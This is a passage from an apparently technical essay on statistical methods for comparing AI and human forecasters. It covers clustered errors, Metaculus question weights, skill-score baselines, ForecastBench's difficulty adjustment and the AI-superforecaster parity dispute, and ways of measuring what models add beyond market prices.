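Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each of many reading passages, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns of the table follow from the ratio of the two errors. The values of r assume clusters of equal size, so they are somewhat too high if the sizes vary.

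| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Effective sample size | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is about a third of RACE-H's. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

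These calculations treat the clusters as independent draws, which is reasonable for reading passages on unrelated subjects but much less so for clusters of forecasting questions that all resolve in the same autumn.

Miller also shows how to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions has to be at least

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the score differences) / δ².

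In Miller's example, two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and the gap to be detected is 0.03. Miller uses a variance of 1/9 and calculates that the test requires 969 questions. But the paper's formula gives a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. If the questions came in clusters of 15 with r = 0.3, the test would require 5.2 times as many, or about 3,800.

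*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements these decades-old methods. It makes clustered, paired comparisons from a table of individual items and can treat repeated answers to the same question as a cluster.

For coding agents, the natural cluster is the repository. The squares of the 12 repository sizes in SWE-bench Verified add up to about 64,600, so m in the formula is 64,600/500, or 129. With m this large, even a small correlation greatly reduces the evidence. The 500 tasks count as 140 independent tasks if r is 0.02, 67 if it is 0.05, and 36 if it is 0.10. The multilingual version has 300 tasks from 42 repositories. If those repositories were equal in size, its tasks would count as about 230 at r = 0.05, more than three times as many as in Verified.

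This matters only if the evaluator wants to know how an agent would do on other projects. An evaluator who cares only about these 12 projects, in these proportions, can treat the repositories as fixed and measure only the variation within them. For an evaluator who wants to generalize to other projects, the clustered standard error is unreliable because so many of the tasks come from Django.

### Metaculus' question weights

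An evaluator can also decide in advance how much each question should count. For its first bot tournament, in 2024, Metaculus proposed giving each of N logically related questions a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

An independent question has a weight of 1. Three related questions get 0.5 each and count as 1.5 questions in total. When Metaculus repeats a question, the second version gets 1/2 and the third gets 1/3, partly because forecasters can copy earlier answers. About 60% of the questions in the analysis had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

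Metaculus gives the example of a group of related questions about which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain type of mpox before 2025. If mpox spread widely, many of the answers would be "Yes", and if it stayed contained, most would be "No". The group therefore provides less evidence than 15 independent questions, but more than a single question, because countries still differ.

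The weights changed the rankings a lot. On 22 September 2024, a Metaculus bot that used GPT-4o was 13th on the unweighted leaderboard and 6th on the weighted one. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as 1.5 questions after weighting. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. These changes show that the rankings depended heavily on a few related questions, but not that the weighted ranking was more accurate. Metaculus took them as a sign of how much noise remained.

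If every pair of questions in a group of N has correlation r, the average is most precise when each question has weight 1/[1 + (N − 1)r]. The group's total weight then equals its effective sample size, so each Metaculus weight implies a value of r. The last column below gives the effective sample size for a group of questions about a series of thresholds, such as "Will X be above 1?" and "Will X be above 2?". It assumes that forecasts are Brier scored, that X is equally likely to fall in each interval, and that one forecaster's probability is higher than the other's by the same amount at every threshold.

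| Questions in group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied r | Effective sample size for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 2.1 |

The rule is almost exactly right for three thresholds. It gives too little weight to pairs and too much to large groups, because the average correlation between thresholds stays near 0.5 however many there are. The tournament's largest group had six questions, so the error there was modest.

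The rule suits the mpox questions better. Suppose each country has a 60% chance of an infection if mpox spreads and a 10% chance if it does not, and mpox is as likely to spread as not. The correlation between two countries is 0.27, and the 15 questions count as 3.1 independent ones, close to the 3.75 that the rule gives. If the chance of an infection when mpox spreads were 80% instead, they would count as only 1.9.

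No formula based only on a group's size can be right for every group. Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are partly subjective and do not capture all the correlations. But the organizers can set the weights before anyone knows the outcomes, so nobody can choose them to favor a particular bot. The weights also work when there are too few clusters to estimate r.

### Bots against professionals

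In Metaculus' contests between bots and professional forecasters, both teams answer the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

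Metaculus published the first five results below with confidence intervals. Wilson reports the Summer 2026 score with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the approximate interval shown. The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the true gap that a contest of that size and variability had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Contest | Bots' score per question | 95% interval | Detectable gap |
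|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 9 |

The first four results show that the professionals were better, but not whether the bots were catching up. As Metaculus points out, a constant true score of −15 would fit all four. The rise to −1.25 in Spring 2026 is much stronger evidence of change, because it is four times its standard error and would remain significant even if the questions in each contest were worth only a quarter as many independent ones. The further change to −0.26 has a p-value of 0.784, so it is almost no evidence of improvement.

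Metaculus still used weights in Spring 2026, but only for some of the questions that the professionals did not answer. Metaculus uses those questions to choose which bots make the team. Removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top and only swapped 8th and 10th place. All 99 questions in the comparison with professionals had a weight of 1, as they did in 2025, so the published intervals do not account for correlation between questions. Metaculus drew these questions at random from a list about three times as long, which should have broken up many of the groups of related questions. Random selection could not remove factors that affect a whole season, such as the state of the economy.

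The allowance can decide whether a result is significant. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the Spring questions, but the average was close because the bots often won by larger margins. If all 99 questions were independent, equally matched teams would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the questions counted as fewer than about 52 independent ones, the split would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

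The Summer result is compatible with a small lead for either team. A true gap of 9 points, or about 9% more or less probability assigned to the actual outcome, would go undetected one time in five. If the questions came in groups of three with r = 0.3, the detectable gap would rise to about 11 points. Metaculus would need about 20 times as many independent questions to detect a 2-point gap if scores varied as much as they did in Summer 2026.

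## Choosing a no-skill baseline and adjusting for difficulty

In the Metaculus contests, both teams answer the same questions, so neither gains from an easier set. Evaluators often have only one forecaster's scores, or scores from forecasters who answered different questions in different years. An average Brier score of 0.05 could come from understanding hard questions well, or from giving 5% to a series of unlikely events. The evaluator therefore has to work out how well someone with no skill could have scored on those questions.

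### Skill scores

Weather forecasters make this comparison with a *skill score*:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score).

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines the skill score as the gain in accuracy over the baseline divided by the largest gain possible. When accuracy is measured with the Brier score, a perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, or 100%. A forecaster that only matches the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

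A forecaster's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research center, lists three common choices: random chance, persistence (nothing changes) and climatology (how often the event usually happens). One ForecastBench question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Chance gives 50%, persistence gives "Yes", and climatology gives the share of such records that usually survive a month.

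The table compares the same forecasts with different baselines. The first two rows cover the best model's forecasts on Bosse and colleagues' questions, 29% of which resolved "Yes". The last two cover the superforecasters' forecasts on 57 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, with scores from Dominus.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
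| Best model | 0.134 | Always 50% | 0.250 | 46% |
| Best model | 0.134 | Always 29% | 0.206 | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 0.083 | Always 50% | 0.250 | 67% |
| Superforecasters | 0.083 | Market price | 0.100 | 17% |

A weak baseline also makes forecasters look more alike. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over a constant 50% forecast, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. Their Brier scores were 0.081 and 0.101. Against a baseline with a Brier score of 0.12, the figures would be 33% and 16%. The order would stay the same, but the superforecasters' improvement would be about twice GPT-4.5's.

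### Credit for knowing the averages

A wrong baseline can also give credit to a forecaster with no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing how the temperature usually varies on each island. The daily maximum temperature averages +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The forecaster must give the probability that it will exceed zero.

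Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island. For each day's forecast, they drew 100 random temperatures from the island's usual distribution and used the share above zero as the probability. These forecasts contain no information about the specific day, so their skill score should be zero. But the usual calculation pools the two islands and uses a baseline of 50%, because the temperature exceeds zero half the time across both. If α is 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. The forecasts then score about 0.135 against the baseline's 0.25, which gives a skill score of 46%. If α is 2, the skill score is 91%.

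The same thing happens when an evaluator mixes questions of different kinds. Suppose 100 questions are about whether a country will have ten times its usual number of riots, which happens 5% of the time, and another 100 are about whether a stock will close higher, which happens 50% of the time. A forecaster that knows only these two averages gives 5% to every riot question and 50% to every stock question. A second forecaster does the same for riots, but gives 70% to the half of the stocks that have a 70% chance of rising and 30% to the half that have a 30% chance.

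| Forecaster | Brier score, riots | Brier score, stocks | Average | Skill score, pooled baseline | Skill score, average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the averages | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 | 25% | 0% |
| Tells some stocks apart | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 0.129 | 35% | 8% |

The pooled baseline gives 27.5% to every question and scores 0.199. Each group's base rate is 0.225 away from the pooled one, so this score is worse than the first forecaster's by 0.225², or 0.051. The first forecaster gets credit for that whole difference. The second forecaster has some skill, but most of its 35% also comes from the difference in base rates between the groups.

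Hamill and Juras propose scoring each group against its own base rate. The evaluator can then average the two skill scores, as in the last column, or average the two baselines' Brier scores and calculate a single skill score from the result. Both methods give the first forecaster zero, but they weight the groups differently. In the single calculation, the stock questions get 84% of the weight because they account for 84% of the baseline's error. A forecaster with a skill score of 40% on stocks and zero on riots gets 34% overall, while one with those scores reversed gets 6%. Averaging the skill scores gives both forecasters 20%.

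Uneven weighting can change a score substantially. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of rain forecasts for the contiguous United States, using a measure that gives random forecasts 0 and perfect ones 1. Pooling all locations gave a score of 0.415. They then sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained heavily enough to count, and the average of the six groups' scores was about 0.28. The forecasts did best where such rain was common, and those places had dominated the pooled score.

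Averaging skill scores has a drawback when events are rare. If a forecaster gives 20% to events with a 5% chance, its expected Brier score is only 0.0225 worse than if it had given 5%, but its skill score for that group is −47%. If the group has 20 questions, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. A baseline that took its base rate from those outcomes would then have a perfect score, and calculating the skill score would mean dividing by zero. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating base rates from a long series of separate data where possible. They also suggest changing the event so that every group has the same base rate. For riots, the evaluator could set each country's threshold at a level that the country exceeded in half of past months.

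Taking the base rate from the test's own outcomes causes another problem when the questions share a factor. In the hidden-coin example, suppose the coin landed heads and two thirds of the flips followed. Against a baseline of 2/3, the calibrated forecaster has a skill score of −12.5%, although nobody could have done better without seeing the coin. Against the long-run rate of 1/2, the calibrated forecaster gets zero, as it should, but the committed forecaster gets 11%, and would have got −33% if the coin had landed tails. A good baseline removes credit for common knowledge, but it does not remove the luck of the shared factor from the score.

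A baseline group contains questions whose events are about equally common, whether or not their outcomes are correlated, so it is not the same as a cluster. The evaluator has to decide how finely to divide the questions, and finer groups reduce the credit a forecaster can earn. A reasonable rule is to separate two groups if anyone could have looked up their different base rates before forecasting. Hamill and Juras also advise running the baseline forecasts through the complete scoring procedure to confirm that they score zero.

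### Forecasters who answered different questions

Grouping by base rate is too crude for comparing forecasters who answered different questions, because two questions of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. As *An IRT forecasting model* points out, a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events it chose to forecast. A *difficulty adjustment* estimates how hard each question was from everyone's scores on it, then subtracts that estimate. The simplest version is a two-way model:

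score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

The evaluator chooses the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. Adding a constant to every forecaster effect and subtracting it from every question effect leaves the errors unchanged, so only differences between forecasters are meaningful. The forecasters must also be connected, either because they answered some of the same questions or because other forecasters link them through a chain of shared questions.

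In an invented example, a group of people answered only the early questions, a new AI model answered only the later ones, and an older model answered both sets.

| Forecaster | Brier score, early questions | Brier score, later questions | Raw average | Effect relative to older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | – | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Older model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 |
| New model | – | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

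On raw averages, the new model is 0.07 behind the people. But the older model's scores suggest that the later questions were harder by 0.06, so after adjustment the new model is only 0.01 behind. This estimate combines two comparisons and includes the error from both. If those errors are independent and each comparison has a standard error of 0.01, the adjusted difference has a standard error of about 0.014. Using many older models reduces the error specific to each one, but it does not help if they all changed in the same way between the two periods.

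### ForecastBench's adjustment

ForecastBench uses the two-way model for its dataset questions, which it generates from databases. For market questions, which come from prediction platforms, it sets the question effect equal to the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the question effect is 0.09. A forecaster that gave 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. Anyone who submitted that day's price would get an adjusted score of zero. The institute told Dominus that entrants on the main leaderboard have tools, which makes the current price the appropriate reference for them.

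The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true accuracy it knew. According to Dominus, the institute's methodology document reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the adjusted scores and true accuracy, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The correlation was 0.64 for raw Brier scores, 0.78 for a skill score, and 0.81 for Metaculus' Peer Score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. This is good evidence that the adjustment beats raw scores when forecasters answer different questions. It is weaker evidence about the order of the few systems at the top of the table, because a ranking can be accurate overall and still put close competitors in the wrong order.

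The leaderboard then converts the result to the Brier Index, a scale on which a constant 50% forecast gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the index. For market questions, the calculation adds the average question effect back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the root from 1 and multiplies by 100. The superforecasters' adjusted market score is −0.0173. In August 2026 the average question effect was 0.0769, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

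In April the superforecasters' index had been 80.3. Their forecasts had not changed, and Dominus attributes the fall to a 37% rise in the average question effect. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute had also described the index as strictly proper, but conceded after a reader's comment that this was an error. The error does not affect the ranking.

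### The parity dispute

ForecastBench's comparison between AI systems and superforecasters relies entirely on these adjustments. The superforecasters, 39 by Dominus's count, forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. When Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025, the leading model, GPT-4.5, had answered none of the same questions, and they called the relative performance of the two "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". In early 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the best AI systems 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters. The latest models had again answered none of the superforecasters' questions.

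In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis of equal accuracy. Two xAI submissions had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

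A p-value of 0.41 is almost no evidence of a difference, but a noisy comparison can miss a large gap, as in the Metaculus contests. The adjusted scores and 95% intervals that Dominus calculated allow an estimate of the gap on market questions. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 and the superforecasters −0.0173, so Cassi led by about 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.012. The true difference could plausibly range from a 0.029 lead for Cassi to a 0.020 lead for the superforecasters, which is as large as the overall gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025. To support a claim of parity, an evaluator would first choose the largest gap that is still unimportant, say 0.005, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.005 and 0.005.

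The institute's announcement included similar cautions, saying that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also reported that 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions and can rank a system after about ten days. The institute considers these early rankings robust. In April, however, Good Judgment had observed that three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters in March had fallen below them as more questions resolved. Questions that resolve within the same ten days are affected by the same weather and stock market, so some movement of this kind is to be expected.

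Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. The age of those forecasts matters because it leaves no recent questions that both the superforecasters and the AI systems answered. Age alone does not make the comparison unfair, because the superforecasters' scores depend on events that followed their own forecasts.

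The superforecasters' working conditions limit what parity with their 2024 median means. Good Judgment says that about eight superforecasters answered each question, under severe time pressure, while even its most basic commissions use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts. It also cites a randomized trial in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. If that advantage carries over, an AI system could match the 2024 median and still lose to a team of superforecasters. This is consistent with the institute's result, which concerns only the median.

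Good Judgment also disputes the choice of questions. It repeats that some market questions resemble dataset questions, and argues that AI developers have had time to study the fixed templates. Training on the templates could produce a real and lasting advantage on ForecastBench that would not extend to other subjects. A further objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices, which would affect what a high market score means.

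Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that directly compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market, and Good Judgment says the superforecasters beat the market. This is little evidence, because the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year and they all depend on the same economy. Good Judgment's main example is September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut 100% and the market gave it a little over 90%. If the market gave it 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064.

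Good Judgment also cited Metaculus' contests between professionals and bots, but these now support its case less well, because the contest in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and the next one, in Summer 2026, both ended almost level. Neither contest needs a difficulty adjustment, but both involve different people and AI systems from ForecastBench. They are therefore better evidence for the general claim that the best AI systems are close to expert forecasters than for the institute's particular estimate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) abandoned an earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and now considers them close. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose commercial interest is opposite to Good Judgment's.

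### What the adjustment assumes across periods

The two-way model assumes that the gap between two forecasters is the same on every question, apart from random error. In the invented example, the people beat the older model by 0.04 on the early questions, so the two-way model predicts that they would have scored 0.14 on the later ones. But gaps may grow when questions are harder. If the older model's score is always 1.5 times the people's, the people would have scored 0.12, and the new model is 0.03 behind them instead of 0.01. We can't tell from the data which prediction is right, because the people answered none of the later questions. Item response models, such as the one in *An IRT forecasting model*, let questions differ both in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good forecasters from bad ones. The gap therefore no longer has to be constant, but the evaluator still has to assume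 that the pattern found in one period holds in the other.

The older models that connect the periods must also stay equally good at forecasting. A language model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so it may do worse on questions about a world that has since changed. The adjustment would then overestimate how hard the later questions are and give newer models too much credit. If the older model in the example had become worse by 0.02, the new model would actually be 0.03 behind the people. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

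For market questions, the adjustment instead assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard in every period. If prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, for example because more traders used AI, current systems would face a tougher standard than the superforecasters did, and the adjustment would understate the systems' progress.

Beating the market may also be easier on some kinds of question. Dominus found that when the market's squared error is higher by 0.10, the average entrant's is higher by only about 0.067. The average entrant's adjusted score therefore improves by 0.033 just because the market did badly. The market's average error was 0.100 on the superforecasters' 57 questions and 0.077 on all market questions. That difference would improve an average entrant's adjusted score by about 0.008, nearly half of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

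Dominus estimates that the effect for the superforecasters is much smaller, at 0.0006, and in the opposite direction. The best forecasters' results vary less with difficulty, and the superforecasters' questions happened to have a fairly balanced mix of certain and uncertain prices. But this estimate compares only the prices, which were known in advance. The market could also have done badly because more surprising things happened after July 2024. Subtracting the market's error would also not remove what the superforecasters gained or lost by departing from its prices on related questions.

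New human forecasts would replace most of these assumptions with data. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced another superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters. Good Judgment expects a new round to repeat the old one's flaws if superforecasters again work alone. Even so, the institute can compare AI systems directly with people and check its extrapolation if current systems answer the same questions on the same day.

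## Measuring what a forecaster adds to the market price

Some language models do little more than repeat the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. It was still the most accurate model on these questions, ahead of several newer ones.

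The market price is a shared factor among forecasters that rely on it, and it can account for most of their apparent accuracy. Dominus compared ForecastBench's runs of the same models on the same questions with and without the price. The median Brier Index score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A constant 50% forecast scores 50, so nearly all of the models' gain over that baseline came from the price.

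A high correlation with the market price does not prove that a forecaster copied it, because a forecaster working alone might reach almost the same probabilities as an accurate market. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the forecaster's departures from the price made its forecasts more accurate. There are three common ways to do this.

### Subtracting the price's score

The simplest measure is the price's average Brier score minus the forecaster's. A positive result means that the forecaster beat the price. But if all forecasters answered the same questions, this measure ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. Let C be the price's average Brier score, and let B₁ and B₂ be the scores of two forecasters. Then

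lead of forecaster 1 over the price = C − B₁, and lead of forecaster 2 = C − B₂,

so lead 1 − lead 2 = B₂ − B₁.

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the market price's Brier score cancels out of the comparison between their leads over the price, so the forecaster with the lower Brier score always has the larger lead. This holds for any baseline, even a useless one. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) extends the result to forecasters who answered different questions. It still holds there because the question effects in a difficulty adjustment absorb the price's score.

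A forecaster's lead over the market price has a meaningful zero point, matching the price, which a table of Brier scores lacks. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, Vaticinus Research found that the price scored 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o came closest, with 0.100, and had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15. A ranking by lead over the price puts GPT-4o first, although it would have done better by submitting the price unchanged.

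### The weight of a forecast beside the price

A forecaster can lose to the price and still know something that the price does not reflect. To find out, the evaluator can blend the two. If q is the price and p the forecast, the blend is q + w(p − q), where a weight w of 0 gives the price and a weight of 1 gives the forecast. Write D for the average squared departure, (p − q)², and A for the average product of the departure and the surprise, (p − q)(y − q), where y is the outcome. The blend's average Brier score is then

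C − 2wA + w²D.

The blend's score is lowest when w = A/D, where it beats the price's score by w²D. Setting w to 1 gives the forecaster's own score, C − 2A + D, which is better than the price's only if A/D is above 1/2. A forecaster whose best weight is between 0 and 1/2 therefore scores worse than the price, but blending its forecasts with the price can still improve on the price alone.

*AIA Forecaster* reports such a case. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, scored 0.126 on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, where the price scored 0.111. The best blend moved the price about a third of the way toward the forecast (a weight of 0.33) and scored 0.106, better than either alone. These figures imply that D was about 0.045, so the forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points.

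The weight is very imprecise for a forecaster that stays close to the price. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the surprise divided by the product of the typical departure and √n, where n is the number of questions. In a market with a Brier score of 0.077, the surprise has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so 122 questions and a typical departure of ten points give a standard error of 0.25. A typical departure of one point gives a standard error of 2.5, which makes the estimate useless.

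Vaticinus Research uses a logistic version, which predicts the outcome from the log odds of the price and of the forecast. (The log odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)].) When ForecastBench added the price to the prompts of 17 models, the weight on their forecasts typically fell by 0.19. The forecasts had become more like the price, and a regression divides weight unreliably between two similar inputs, so the drop does not establish that the models had stopped using their own knowledge.

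### The gain in likelihood

The third measure avoids that problem by ignoring how the credit is divided. The evaluator fits one logistic regression with the price alone and another with the price and the forecast. Each regression's average log-likelihood is the average log score of the probabilities it fits to the questions. The *likelihood gain* is how much this average rises when the forecast is added, measured in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm. A gain of 0.09 nats means that the fitted probability of what actually happened typically rose by 9%, for example from 60% to about 65.5%. A gain of 0.001 nats means a rise of 0.1%.

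The price-only regression can already shift all the prices or make them all more extreme, so a forecaster gets no credit for such a uniform correction or for a constant lean towards "Yes" in log odds.

Adding a useless forecast still improves the fit a little, because the regression adapts to chance patterns. With N questions, the expected improvement is about 1/(2N), which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount.

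That correction does not account for shared factors. In the hidden coin example, suppose half the questions ask whether a flip will land heads and half ask whether it will land tails. The market prices every question at 50%, while the committed forecaster gives 2/3 to heads and 1/3 to tails.

| Weight on the committed forecast | Gain if hidden coin is heads | Gain if hidden coin is tails | Average |
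|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 in advance | +0.057 | −0.174 | −0.059 |
| Fitted to the outcomes | +0.057 | +0.057 | +0.057 |

In the tails world, the regression gives the forecast a weight of −1, which reverses the bet after the result is known. The committed forecaster therefore gets as much credit for being consistently wrong as for being consistently right. The gain stays at 0.057 nats however many questions depend on the coin. Fitting the weight on half the questions and scoring the other half makes no difference, because both halves depend on the same coin. The evaluator has to fit the weight in one round and score it in another, with a new draw of the factor in between. A negative weight is a warning even when only one round is available.

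### What frontier models added in 25 rounds

Vaticinus Research applied these measures to 370,972 forecasts on resolved market questions from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. Their forecasts added about 0.001 nats to the price on average. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in July 2024, the only round with published human forecasts. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, so it may benefit commercially from a finding that general-purpose models add little.

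The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence, because hundreds of model and prompt combinations answered the same questions. Dominus, whose data set is slightly larger, counted 423,396 forecasts but only about 3,200 questions with both a known outcome and known prices.

Vaticinus Research also tested whether each measure can rank individual models. It randomly split each round's questions in half, ranked the models on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This *split-half reliability* averaged 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for the regression weight and 0.09 for the likelihood gain. The last two are too unreliable to rank individual models on one round of questions. We would also expect a low value for the likelihood gain if none of the models added anything to the market price, since there would then be no true order.

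Both halves of a round share the same elections and markets, so the 0.87 is not evidence of skill. If a single hidden coin flip determined the ranking in each round, the ranking would be perfectly reliable within a round but would reverse in any round where the coin landed the other way.

The study reports that the gain fell by 0.004 nats a year, and concludes that newer models add no more than older ones. The fall appears only after the correction for chance, and without it the trend is slightly upward and far from significant. Recent rounds have only about 40 to 100 resolved questions, so their correction is 0.005 to 0.0125 nats, several times the gain itself. Models released in 2026 have an average estimated gain of −0.0024, even though the true gain cannot be negative, since the regression could ignore the forecast. The results are good evidence that the gain stayed small, but they only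 weakly support the claim that it shrank.

The evidence also comes mostly from models working without research. Bastani and colleagues note that ForecastBench's own runs use basic prompts and no news. A model whose knowledge ends months before the forecast has little chance of improving on a price that traders update daily. Systems that outside teams submitted, including some that search the web, gained an average of 0.0040 nats, but most of that came from a single round.

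### Checking 527 entries against the price

The pseudonymous writer Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries in August 2026. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better.

Dominus describes the price used in the test as the one entrants were shown, but it was the price on the day forecasts were due. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the prompts contain a price from about ten days earlier. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A forecaster that repeated the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.0076 worse than the newer price, and over enough questions it would count as significantly worse.

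Dominus also calculated what such a copier would get on the Brier Index. By the index's formula, adding 0.0076 to the average question effect of 0.0769 gives

100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.93.

On the leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored 70.93 or lower, so about three quarters of the entrants could have done at least as well by returning the number they were given. This proportion is a fairer summary than the count of 442.

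The finding that no entry beat the price is weaker than it sounds. Dominus drew 2,000 bootstrap samples for each entry, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005. With 527 tests, the correction requires a p-value below 0.0001 if only one entry beat the price, so a single AI system could not have passed, even with a large and real advantage. At least six entries would have had to reach 0.0005 for any of them to pass.

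Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) are clearly ahead of the newer price. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to it after it had topped the same leaderboard, based largely on the same outcomes.

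### The superforecasters' lead in July 2024

Both studies use human results from the same round, with 56 resolved market questions in one analysis and 57 in the other. Vaticinus Research gives the market price a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecasters' median 0.087, a lead of 0.044. Dominus gives 0.100 and 0.083, a lead of 0.017. The market scores probably differ because Vaticinus Research used the older price from the prompts. If so, about 60% of the superforecasters' lead disappears once the market price reflects the same ten days of news that they had.

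Those ten days were unusually eventful. Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024, the day the forecasts were due, a possibility prediction markets had taken seriously for weeks (Fortune, 2024). On the superforecasters' questions, the newer price was better than the older one by about 0.03, four times the usual difference. The language models mostly had no news from that period, so part of the gap between 0.09 and 0.001 nats may reflect access to news rather than judgment.

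The individual superforecasters' gains may also be overstated. The 23 forecasters answered an average of only about 28 questions each, and a regression with two inputs can fit so few outcomes very closely by chance. If a forecast happens to separate every "Yes" from every "No", the fitted probabilities go to 0 and 1, and the forecaster gets credit for removing all of the price's error. The correction of 0.018 nats is too small for such cases. The median forecast's gain, 0.117 nats after correction, is more reliable because it covers all 56 questions.

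Both studies also resample single questions, as if the outcomes were independent. The round came less than four months before the presidential election, and neither study reports how many of its questions depended on the result. A few would be enough to matter. If k of n questions share a factor that gives their scores a correlation of r, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

1 + k(k − 1)r/n.

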